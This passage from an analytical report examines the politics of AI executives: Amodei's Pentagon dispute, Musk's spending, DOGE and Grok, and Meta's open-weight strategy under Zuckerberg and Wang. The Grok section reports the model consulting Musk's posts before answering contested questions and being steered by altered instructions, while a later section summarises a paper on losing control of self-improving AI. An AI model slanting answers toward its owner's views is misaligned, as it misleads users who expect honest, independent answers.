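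Those estimates come from a company that needed to prove harm in court. The government answered with reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave those reports little weight because her injunction had already blocked most of the measures. Later growth is also weak evidence of what Amodei expected in February. He may have thought Hegseth was bluffing, since the two threats contradicted each other, or that the courts would quickly step in. He may have hoped refusing would please his staff and attract customers.

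Even so, Amodei could have tried a less risky course. Altman accepted "all lawful purposes", said that his principles were safe and kept the Pentagon as a customer. Amodei instead held to the two restrictions after the deadline, and again after Trump and Hegseth had shown that they would carry out their threats. Nobody could reasonably have expected to profit from this at the time, so the commercial explanation is weak here.

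He also acted differently over Gulf investment, when he reasoned that there was little point in refusing money that competitors would take. A competitor accepted the Pentagon's terms within hours, and he still refused them. His refusal is strong evidence that he believes in those two limits, but not that he is generally reluctant to strengthen the American military, which he was willing to help with foreign intelligence and offensive hacking. He would have had no reason to risk his company over two exceptions if he had cared only about American power.

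## Elon Musk: an AI company owner in government

In February 2026, Musk's company xAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its model, Grok, for all lawful purposes, while Amodei was refusing to accept the same condition for Claude. Musk had helped fund Trump's election in 2024 and worked in the White House in 2025, and he went on to outspend every other donor in the 2026 elections. The US Constitution bars him from the presidency because he is not a natural-born citizen, so he has gained power in Washington mainly through donations and appointments.

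### The 2024 campaign

According to Fortune (2024), Musk had made only modest political donations before 2024. He says he voted for Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton and Joe Biden. He endorsed Trump in July 2024, and year-end federal filings show that he spent more than $290 million on that year's election (Wright and Leeds-Matthews, *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election*).

Most of the money went to America PAC, a super PAC that Musk founded to turn out people who seldom vote. In March 2024 the Federal Election Commission relaxed the ban on coordination between super PACs and campaigns, allowing them to plan door-knocking together. According to Fortune, that ruling let Trump's campaign rely on a group that Musk funded almost alone. America PAC also gave voters $1 million cheques, which cost Musk more than $40 million in total. The Hill's *Musk spent at least $250M to help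 elect Trump, filings show* notes that the PAC listed each winner as a "spokesperson consultant".

The same article describes a second group, RBG PAC, which tried to make Trump's position on abortion look more moderate. It registered on 16 October, late enough that it did not have to name its donors until after the election. Musk was the only donor, giving $20.5 million.

### Official and contractor at once

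On 20 January 2025, Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order. It was not a real department, which only Congress can create. DOGE sent small teams into federal agencies to cancel contracts, cut staff and access computer systems. Musk joined as a special government employee, a status that lets people work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their businesses.

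The administration gave conflicting accounts of Musk's authority. In February a White House official told a federal court that Musk was a senior adviser who could not make government decisions. About two weeks later Trump told Congress that Musk headed DOGE. Judge Theodore Chuang, in Maryland, accepted Trump's account and ruled in March that Musk had probably exercised powers reserved for properly appointed officers when DOGE dismantled USAID, the foreign aid agency. An appeals court suspended the ruling ten days later, partly because it thought other officials had approved the decisions.

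Federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in government matters that affect their own finances. Several federal agencies were investigating Musk's companies, which also had billions of dollars in federal contracts. The White House said Musk would excuse himself if he came across a conflict, so he would be the first to decide whether he had one. His financial disclosure was confidential, and Trump had dismissed most of the inspectors general at large agencies and then the head of the Office of Government Ethics.

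Democratic staff on a Senate investigations subcommittee estimated that Musk and his companies faced $2.37 billion in possible liability on the day Trump took office, from 65 actual or potential actions by 11 agencies. The estimate came from his political opponents. It shows how much he stood to gain from weaker agencies, but it isn't evidence that he interfered with any of the cases.

DOGE's access to personal data raised a concern specific to AI, since government records would be valuable for training a model. In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people, that DOGE staff were using a customised version of Grok to analyse federal data. Ethics lawyers said this could break the conflict-of-interest law if Musk had taken part in the decision, but Reuters did not establish that he had. In June the Supreme Court let DOGE use Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. In January 2026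 the Justice Department admitted that DOGE staff had shared some of those records through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved, and that one of them had signed an agreement with a political group looking for voter fraud. This was a serious failure to protect the data, but the department did not connect it to xAI.

The evidence that Musk's government position won contracts for Grok is weak. The Pentagon's agreement with xAI came in July 2025, after he had left the government and quarrelled with Trump, and three competitors received agreements with the same maximum value. That September the government's purchasing agency offered Grok to any federal agency for 42 cents for 18 months. OpenAI and Anthropic had already offered their models for a dollar, so all three companies were giving up revenue to get officials used to their products. Senator Elizabeth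 Warren, a Democrat, reasonably asked the Pentagon why it had chosen xAI, whose model had just produced antisemitic posts, but favouritism is only one possible explanation.

### The break with Trump

Musk left the government at the end of May 2025. He had promised at a rally to cut at least $2 trillion, but DOGE was claiming savings of about $175 billion, many of which reporters could not verify. Within days he called Trump's main tax and spending bill a "disgusting abomination" because it would increase the national debt. He said Trump would have lost the election without him, and Trump threatened to cancel contracts with Musk's companies. Tesla, Musk's car company, lost about 14% of its market value on 5 June.

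The bill also ended tax credits for buyers of electric cars, and Trump said this was the real reason for Musk's anger. Musk answered that Congress could keep that cut if it removed the wasteful spending. Whichever man was right, Musk put his companies at risk by publicly fighting a president who could cancel their contracts, so adaptation to whoever governs does not explain the fight.

On 5 July, the day after Trump signed the bill, Musk announced a new party, the America Party. It would contest two or three Senate seats and eight to ten House districts, enough to hold the deciding vote in a closely divided Congress. He argued that the country had a one-party system on debt and waste. He had also promised to make sure that Republicans who voted for the bill lost their primaries.

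Musk did not keep the promise. By August the Wall Street Journal had reported that he had put the party on hold, which he disputed. In January 2026 he gave $10 million to a super PAC backing a Republican Senate candidate in Kentucky. *Musk plans massive push for GOP in midterms* (Isenstadt, 2026) reports that he revived America PAC in July. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) lists $30 million for the main super PAC supporting House Republicans, who had passed the bill he called an abomination a year before. Musk may still worry about the national debt, but he no longer treats it as a reason to oppose Republicans.

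### The 2026 elections

Counts of Musk's spending in the 2026 cycle range from $445 million to $515 million. Mesa's figure of $445.6 million covers spending up to 14 October and includes money from a non-profit that Musk controls. *‘I’ve done enough’* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a New York Times count of $474 million, which adds state filings. Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026) reports a Bloomberg count of $486 million, made after new filings in December. *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed* (Porter, 2026) cites CNBC for $515 million and adds that America PAC refunded $20 million after the election. Even the lowest count exceeds his 2024 total by more than $150 million.

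Musk donated to the 2026 midterm campaigns with less publicity than in 2024, when he jumped about on stage and called himself "Dark gothic MAGA", after Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again". ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026) reports that more than $276 million of his donations came after July, and that he and Trump reconciled, with Trump presenting him with the National Medal of Science in October.

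Musk spent nearly half the money, more than $200 million, trying to elect Ken Paxton to the Senate from Texas, where Tesla and SpaceX have their headquarters, but the Democrat James Talarico won. Republicans lost both chambers of Congress, though most of the candidates Musk backed won. Porter quotes a BBC count that 44 of the 106 lost.

A donor can also influence candidates who win without his help. An expert interviewed in *'He basically gets to steer a political party'* (Rogelberg, 2026) argued that such spending determines which issues politicians discuss. The size of the defeat may weaken that influence. Talarico told voters that Musk was trying to buy the state, and Democrats now have a rich opponent to campaign against.

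### Musk's account of his motives

Four days before the election, Musk gave his reasons on X, the social network he owns. He claimed that if Democrats won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2028, they would admit two new states, enlarge the Supreme Court and give legal status to everyone living in the country illegally, which would let them rule permanently. He said that 51 Republican senators in 2029 would prevent this, and wrote that "Other reasons are irrelevant compared to this one" (post reproduced in Commander, 2026, *Elon Musk Says "I’m not MAGA" following devastating GOP midterm losses*).

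Two weeks after the defeat, he told a New York Times conference that he was "ideologically quite moderate" and did not want Republicans to have too much power either. He felt "pretty foolish" about having spent so much. He said he was not MAGA if that meant blindly following the party's policies.

His spending partly fits his stated reason. Senators elected in 2026 serve until 2033, so someone worried about 2029 would put money into Senate races, as he mostly did. But House members elected in 2026 face reelection in 2028, so the $30 million for House Republicans could do little about the danger he described. Republican majorities would also have spared him the investigations that Democrats are planning. Sataua (2026) reports in *Elon Musk went from ‘dark MAGA’ to ‘not MAGA’* that the incoming chair of the House Oversight Committee intends to examine Musk's businesses and his work at DOGE.

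Musk's fear about immigration looks sincere. He made almost the same prediction in September 2024, when he wrote that a Trump defeat would make that election the last one, and he still held this fear after his quarrel with Trump. His donations are weaker evidence of conviction than their size suggests, because $486 million is about 0.05% of the roughly $1 trillion he was worth in October 2026. A household worth $200,000 would give the same share by donating about $100.

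Musk talks about whether the United States will survive as a democracy and who may live there, so his politics have a nationalist element that Altman's and Amodei's lack. But he rarely presents his AI company as an instrument of American power.

### A decade of warnings about AI

Musk's opinions about AI have changed less than his party loyalties. In October 2014 he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that building AI was like "summoning the demon", and that he was increasingly inclined to favour national and perhaps international regulation. In 2017 he urged US governors to regulate AI before a disaster happened. That September he wrote that competition between countries for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. That view was nearly the opposite of AI nationalism, although he had privately told his OpenAI cofounders that summer that China's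 ambitions might be a reason to change course.

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had registered his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter appeared, and he announced it in July. A pause would have given xAI time to catch up with OpenAI. Musk said he would have preferred to stop the technology but thought this unrealistic, so he would try to build it well. Altman and Amodei had each reasoned the same way. A commercial motive for signing the letter is hard to dismiss, but it can't explain the warnings Musk had been giving for almost nine years, most of them before he had an AI company of his own to protect.

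Musk's support for SB 1047 is better evidence. This California bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. In August 2024, Musk called it "a tough call" and said the state should probably pass it. He had endorsed Trump six weeks earlier, and some of Trump's main supporters among technology investors were fighting the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Backing the bill brought Musk no obvious favour with his new allies, though it would have burdened his competitors as much as xAI.

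Musk is less friendly to other kinds of AI regulation. In July 2025 xAI signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers but refused the chapters on transparency and copyright, calling parts of the code harmful to innovation. That December it sued California over a law that requires developers to describe their training data. The rules xAI resisted would have exposed its own methods, though its position could also reflect a principled distinction between preventing catastrophes and interfering in business. xAI has not always been cautious itself. It published no safety report when it released Grok 4 in July 2025, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission.

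On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. Musk replied, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace over a span of nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Trump disagreed. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI and had the executives to lunch, with Musk on his left. The result was a voluntary safety accord, described in CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Musk was then giving Trump's party more money than anyone else, and was better placed than Amodei or Altman to ask it for a binding law. Yet he told voters in his November post that only one issue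 mattered in the election, and it was not AI. He kept his opinion about the danger of AI each time he changed political sides, but he put immigration and control of the Senate first when deciding how to spend his money.

His position on China has also been fairly steady. In July 2023 he told two members of Congress that he expected China to cooperate on rules, and that he had warned Chinese officials a superintelligence could take power from the Communist Party. He acknowledged having "some vested interests" in China, where Tesla made about half of its cars at its Shanghai factory. In January 2026 he predicted that China would far exceed the rest of the world in computing power for AI because it was adding so much electricity. Amodei would treat such a forecast as an emergency. Adopting Amodei's view of China would be expensive for Musk, so we can infer little about his beliefs from his milder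 tone.

### Grok looks up its owner

Musk can also express his politics through xAI's products. In July 2025, within two days of Grok 4's release, users noticed that it sometimes searched for his opinions before answering contested questions. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok about Israel and the Palestinians and found that 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

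In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes repeating the test with a new paid account. He asked which side Grok supported and demanded a one-word answer. On his first attempt, the model searched X for Musk's posts containing words such as "Israel" and "Gaza". Reporters at TechCrunch got similar results on abortion and immigration. But The Decoder notes that a question about the best type of mango produced no search for Musk. These tests were small, and Willison conceded that his was a trick question. But they were easy to repeat, and Musk's name appeared in the model's log of its reasoning.

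Willison did not think anyone had ordered this. Before each conversation, xAI gave Grok instructions to find sources representing all sides. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on detecting ideological steering, reproduces a version of these instructions as its neutral baseline. That version also lets Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and look for a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". Willison guessed that Grok could connect itself with xAI, and xAI with Musk, and used his opinion in place of its own. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later and said it had changed the instructions to stop the behaviour. If this explanation is right, an owner who is famous enough can influence a model's answers without telling anyone to change them.

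Employees had also changed Grok's instructions on purpose. In February 2025 Grok was told to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI blamed a new employee. In May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and started publishing the instructions. In July, after Musk had complained that Grok repeated the views of the mainstream media, Grok was given new instructions not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Two days later it praised Hitler. xAI apologised and said that a faulty update had been active for 16 hours.

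The New York Times measured the effect of the changes between May and July by asking Grok 41 political questions, written by the research organisation NORC, under successive sets of instructions. By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The instructions changed Grok's politics, but imprecisely. Musk's interventions in single cases were more precise. When Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, he called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day, Grok named low birth rates, one of Musk's favourite subjects.

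### Grokipedia

Musk had been attacking Wikipedia for years. In December 2024 he told people to stop donating to "Wokepedia" until it restored balance, in a post cited in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026). In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that Grokipedia's entries on members of Congress and the British Parliament relied more on low-quality sources than Wikipedia's did. Grokipedia's article on Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, included an accusation that Musk himself had made about Starmer's time as chief prosecutor.

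*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) is the most careful test of whether Grokipedia serves its owner's politics. It compares Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies of up to 1,614 American politicians. A program estimated how likely the author of each sentence was to support conservatives and how likely to support liberals, and the difference between the two gave a biography's lean. In February 2026, 89% of Republicans had a more conservative-sounding biography in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, compared with 53% of Democrats.

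Koch and Posztos think this is because Grokipedia exaggerates ideology rather than favouring a party. For the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, they compared each biography's lean with a standard score of how conservative the person's votes were. Lean rose about twice as steeply with that score in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia, so the biographies of the most liberal politicians were further left in Grokipedia and those of the most conservative were further right. But by their fitted line, the biography of a politician exactly at the centre of the scale also shifts right by 0.067, over half the average Republican shift. Only the biographies of clearly liberal politicians do not shift right.

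Koch and Posztos also tested whether the encyclopedia favoured Musk's candidates. The biographies of 27 Republicans in races where America PAC had spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172, against 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similar races without its money. The difference is well within the range of chance, though with so few politicians the test could have missed a modest bias. This result counts against the idea that xAI rewrote biographies to help particular campaigns. Whether Musk's general outlook shaped the encyclopedia remains unclear, because Koch and Posztos had no comparable encyclopedia written by another company's model, and their program can't always distinguish describing a conservative position from endorsing it.

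## Mark Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang: open models as an American asset

In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg tried to secure the option of serving in government without giving up control of Facebook, now Meta, through a new share structure that the company proposed. Musk did something similar nine years later, when he worked in the White House while owning companies with federal contracts. Zuckerberg has never run for office or taken a government post. He has usually talked about American power to defend something his company wanted to do, which since 2024 has mostly been releasing open-weight models. Alexandr Wang, who joined him in 2025 to run Meta's AI work, was already publicly known for arguing that the United States needs to beat China.

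### The government service clause

In December 2015 Zuckerberg promised to give away 99% of his Facebook shares over his lifetime, which would eventually have ended his voting majority. Facebook planned to issue two non-voting shares for every existing share, so that he could sell or donate the new ones and keep control. According to Fortune (2016), he would also have kept control if he left for up to two years to take a "government position or office". Digital Trends reports that TechCrunch read the terms differently and found no time limit as long as he kept at least 30% of his class B shares, which carry extra votes.

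Shareholders sued within days. Their complaint, quoted by Fortune (2016), accused Zuckerberg of wanting to keep his power "while selling off large amounts of his stockholdings". That December the court unsealed his private texts with Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist on Facebook's board who sat on the committee negotiating with him over the plan. Financial Advisor reports that Andreessen warned Zuckerberg what the committee would ask and, during one call, texted him which of his arguments weren't working. Erskine Bowles, a committee member who had been President Bill Clinton's chief of staff, worried that the clause on government service would look particularly irresponsible. The Irish Times' *Court filings hint at possible political future for Mark Zuckerberg* reports that Zuckerberg and two directors argued about how to present the clause to shareholders.

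The texts are good evidence that Zuckerberg wanted the option, since he asked for it in private and it survived a director's objection, but poor evidence that he planned to use it. AzVision's *Facebook court filings hint at possible political future for Mark Zuckerberg* quotes a message proposing to concede the clause because it was "likely a moot point" and would "probably never matter". Zuckerberg was 31 and expected to run Facebook for decades, so he might have wanted the freedom without having any office in mind.

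The board and the shareholders approved the plan, with Zuckerberg casting most of the votes. Facebook dropped it in September 2017, days before he was due to testify. He explained that the share price had risen so much that he could pay for his philanthropy and still keep control for at least 20 years.

### The tour of 2017

In January 2017 Zuckerberg resolved to have met people in every US state by the end of the year. He still had about 30 states left to visit. He fed a calf on a Wisconsin dairy farm and ate dinner with an Ohio family who had voted for Obama and then for Trump. A photographer who had covered presidents came along, and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, his philanthropic company, hired Obama's former campaign manager, David Plouffe. Many reporters thought it looked like the start of a presidential campaign.

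Zuckerberg told BuzzFeed News that month that he had no plans to run. In May he wrote on Facebook that he wasn't running and wanted a broader perspective for his work at the company and the Initiative. Altman also denied being interested in office that year but later admitted under oath that he had been, so a denial from 2017 doesn't prove much. Zuckerberg's is more believable because he never followed the tour with a campaign. But in March 2018 a scandal that would have ruined most candidates broke over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had misused Facebook users' data.

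The tour also had an ordinary business explanation. Critics were blaming Facebook for spreading false news before the 2016 election, so Zuckerberg had good reason to be seen listening to voters. The evidence that he wanted public office is therefore weak, though there is very strong evidence that he wanted permanent control of Facebook.

### From cryptocurrency to open source

While Zuckerberg hoped to get Facebook unblocked in China, he learned Mandarin, gave a talk in it at a Beijing university in 2014 and went jogging in Tiananmen Square in 2016. After that effort failed, he began to warn Washington about Chinese competition. In his notes for a 2018 hearing, he used this warning to argue against breaking up Facebook. In October 2019 he used it to defend Libra, a digital currency that Facebook wanted to launch, telling Congress that China was about to launch something similar and that Libra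 would extend American financial leadership.

Zuckerberg applied it to AI in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published with Meta's largest Llama model. Much of the letter gave openly commercial reasons. He resented how Apple's rules had limited his products, and he didn't want to depend on another company's AI. He explained that he could afford to give models away because Meta didn't make its money by selling access to them.

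Zuckerberg also argued against keeping American models closed to deny them to China, as some people wanted. He said this would fail because a model fits on a thumb drive, Chinese spies are good at stealing and most technology companies have poor security. He thought that if models were closed, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the best AI, while start-ups and universities went without. The day after the letter appeared, he called the idea of locking AI down against China "really wrong", according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg opposes locking China down on AI technology* (2024).

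Time names two bills then before lawmakers that could have stopped Meta from releasing its strongest models: California's SB 1047 and the federal ENFORCE Act, which would have helped officials restrict exports of AI systems. Zuckerberg's argument about China was a direct reply to the ENFORCE Act. As with the breakup and Libra, he made the argument when officials were threatening something he wanted to do. The timing suggests commercial strategy, though he may also believe the argument.

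### Llama joins the military

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an older Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called this use unauthorised. It also said that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was spending so heavily on its own AI.

Three days later Meta made an exception to its terms for American defence and security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Scale AI, the company Wang then ran. Scale announced Defense Llama, a version adapted for military planning and intelligence work. Meta presented this as a way for open models to help America lead. This made some sense, because the ban on military use had restrained only people who obeyed the licence, and Chinese officers did not. But the change also let Meta respond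 to an embarrassing story the day before a presidential election.

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump's inauguration, Zuckerberg ended Meta's American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. He said Meta would work with Trump against foreign governments that were "going after American companies", presenting European regulation of Facebook as an attack on the United States. Later that month Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the 2021 suspension of his accounts.

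Zuckerberg had defended free expression in a long speech in 2019, so some of these views were not new. But adaptation to the new government explains the timing of Meta's changes better than conviction does. He had built up the fact-checking programme while critics demanded it, and he dismantled it when a president who hated it was about to take office. Trump, who had threatened him with prison, said "Probably" when asked whether Meta was responding to his threats.

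### Wang's war

Wang grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where the United States designed the atomic bomb and where his parents, immigrants from China, worked as physicists. In 2016 he cofounded Scale AI, which paid people to label training data for AI companies and later sold software and data services to the Pentagon.

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Wang bought a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post addressed to the president. It read, "America must win the AI war." In an accompanying letter, he asked the government to spend more on computing power and data. Scale sold data, so he would have benefited. But he had already published *The AI War and How to Win It* in 2022, under Biden, and warned Congress about China in 2023. He therefore held his position through a change of government, though it never cost him money, because Scale had military contracts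 the whole time.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Six weeks after the advertisement, Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Its main proposal is a theory of deterrence. The theory starts from the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research, so that each generation rapidly builds a better one. A country that completed this process first might acquire weapons and intelligence that no other country could resist, or it might lose control of what it had built. Rival governments would have reason to fear the project either way.

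Those governments would therefore try to stop it. They could start by spying, then hack the training run or damage the power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Attacking would be easier than defending, because frontier training needs enormous buildings that are hard to hide. If every government knows its rivals can wreck an attempt at dominance, none has much to gain from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang named this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described relations between the superpowers.

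They wanted governments to make it more stable by saying in advance which projects would provoke sabotage, so that nobody would attack an ordinary data centre by mistake. They also wanted countries to build the largest data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and suggested that countries could eventually agree to inspections.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on detection. A missile launch is unmistakable, but outsiders may not know how close a laboratory is to automating its own research. They could sabotage the project too late to prevent anything, or so early that they needlessly start a war. Sabotage also only delays a project if its researchers and code survive. If training becomes cheap enough to spread over many small sites, attackers will no longer have the large target that the theory depends on.

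The paper also called for governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips and making sure that nobody leaked or stole the weights of models capable of mass harm. It recommended that the United States make more chips at home and bring AI into its armed forces to stay competitive.

This nationalism is more cautious than the advertisement's. The paper opposed an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, arguing that China would see it coming and respond. Wang could, without contradicting himself, want America to win in chips, drones and military software but avoid a race to superintelligence. But in June 2025, three months after the paper appeared, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale, and Wang left to lead a new division named Meta Superintelligence Labs.

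### What Meta opened and what it kept

In July 2025 Zuckerberg published a short letter on "personal superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that serves an individual's goals. In an interview that Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), Wang says he helped write it. In the letter, as quoted by VentureBeat, Zuckerberg reported "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". *Superintelligence Strategy* had treated self-improving AI as the development most likely to provoke an attack.

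The letter also partly withdrew the 2024 promise. Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). He did not mention China or American leadership, and he no longer made the national argument for open models at a time when Meta was preparing to close its own.

| Date | Model | Weights |
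|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Open |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model | Previewed but not released |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, small enough for a personal computer | Open |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed; Meta would not say whether it would open them |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed |
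| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open, under Meta's own licence |

In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta calls its October release the most capable American open-weight model. Lambert (2026), a researcher who follows open models closely, agrees in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, but thinks the release is probably a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. That would make it older than the closed Muse Spark 1.3 and weaker than Muse Wonder, which Lambert puts roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, points to European law as a motive unrelated to America, since it exempts some open models from certain duties but gives no such exemption at the frontier.

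### The national argument returns

By the summer of 2026 Meta was preparing to release some open models again, and Zuckerberg had returned to writing about American leadership. He published an article in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July and a 6,500-word Meta essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, on 10 August.

Zuckerberg's main argument is about the balance of power between individuals and institutions. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He applies the same reasoning to hacking and business. This reasoning works best where two sides compete on similar terms, and less well for biological weapons, for the reason Amodei gave in July. Zuckerberg admits that there are few precedents for judging that risk.

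He also does not apply the principle to his own company, where he still holds most of the votes. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he promised that Meta's independent directors would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. But he can outvote all the other shareholders in electing those directors.

In the passages about the national interest, Zuckerberg mostly makes requests. He warned that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger American leadership. He wanted power plants and data centres built faster, and WDEZ quotes his complaint that American labs face "many additional restrictions on training data". *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that he also defended distillation, the practice Amodei wants to restrict, because "you can learn from anything you can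 observe". Meta would gain from all of these changes because it had expensive data centres and its models trailed its rivals'. It has also financed super PACs to support politicians who agree with it.

Zuckerberg's opposition to restricting Chinese open models is harder to explain by self-interest. Some officials wanted to keep these models out of the American market, which would have removed Meta's strongest competitors in open AI. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him writing that restricting foreign models was not "an effective solution". He may have feared that a government able to ban Chinese open models would restrict American ones next, but a chief executive who cared only about market share would still have been tempted by the ban.

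### Did the move change either man?

Meta became more closed after Wang arrived. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that he and other leaders of the new lab had discussed dropping Behemoth, the most powerful open model Meta had planned, in favour of a closed one. But Zuckerberg had already said in 2024 that Meta would stop releasing models if it became irresponsible to do so. Meta's business also changed, which is a simpler explanation than Wang's influence. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg explained that Meta could release its models openly because it didn't sell access to them, but by October 2026 it was selling access to Muse Wonder.

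Wang's tone changed more. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he predicted open-source AI would dominate and said its centre of gravity must stay in the United States. He expected Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and regarded foreign adoption as a good thing, which is an unusual position for someone who thinks his country is at war.

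Wang hasn't strictly contradicted himself, because *Superintelligence Strategy* called for restricting access only to the weights of dangerous models. Meta says that Muse Spark Open met the company's safety thresholds, and Wang cites security as one reason for keeping the best models closed. Whether he has kept to the paper's position therefore depends on tests that Meta runs itself. He still wants America to lead, but he now describes leadership as foreigners using American technology, which Meta needs them to do.

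### Twenty-five companies and a letter

Many other companies made the same case in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter of 24 July 2026 that Anthropic declined to sign. It appeared eight days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a Chinese open model close to the frontier, and while Washington was debating restrictions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent safety-based limits on open weights. Andreessen's investment firm was one of the original signatories, and by August the letter had 235 signatories, including OpenAI.

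The letter, published as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), never mentions China. It compares open models with open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. Start-ups, hospitals and factories could adapt an open model without paying frontier prices or depending on one supplier. The letter admits that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argues that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders don't notice. It also asks policymakers to help researchers get more computing power.

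Most importantly, it redefines leadership, which it says the world will judge "not by one frontier AI model" but by how widely American open technology spreads. Openness helps almost by definition by that measure. France's Mistral and Germany's Black Forest Labs were also among the initial signatories, so at least some signatories must have cared more about open models than about American leadership.

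Amodei's reply focused on attackers and compulsory testing. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg's August essay about open source but rejected the rest of his vision. Its policy counsel told the Associated Press that if everyone used Meta's models, even open ones, only Meta would benefit. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) was more supportive, arguing that domestic rules penalising open models would give other countries the lead in them.

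### Rivals can download them too

If leadership means having capabilities that China lacks, as it does for Amodei, publishing a model can't help, because Chinese engineers can download it the same day. The Chinese army's researchers got Llama this way. Zuckerberg replies that spies would steal the weights anyway, but this is only partly convincing, because theft takes time, may fail and gives the victim a reason to improve its security.

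The objection is somewhat weaker than it was in 2024, because Chinese companies no longer have much to learn from American open models. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open behind Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, two Chinese models that were already free to download. Excluding Muse Spark Open and another new American model, he counts more than 20 Chinese open models that are better than the best remaining Western one.

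The United States also benefits less from its open models when they trail, but it may still benefit. Lambert finds that developers adopt Western open models far more readily than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, so a decent American model could win back many developers who use Chinese ones. a16z, Andreessen's firm, says that 80% of developers building with open-source AI use Chinese tools, but the firm invests in companies that would profit from American support for open models.

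It is less clear what the United States could do with that influence. In June 2026 Washington cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's closed models with one order. It could not do the same with Muse Spark Open, since anyone who has the weights can keep running them. Open models can spread American technology and goodwill, and they appeal to governments that fear American pressure, but they give Washington almost no way to apply that pressure.

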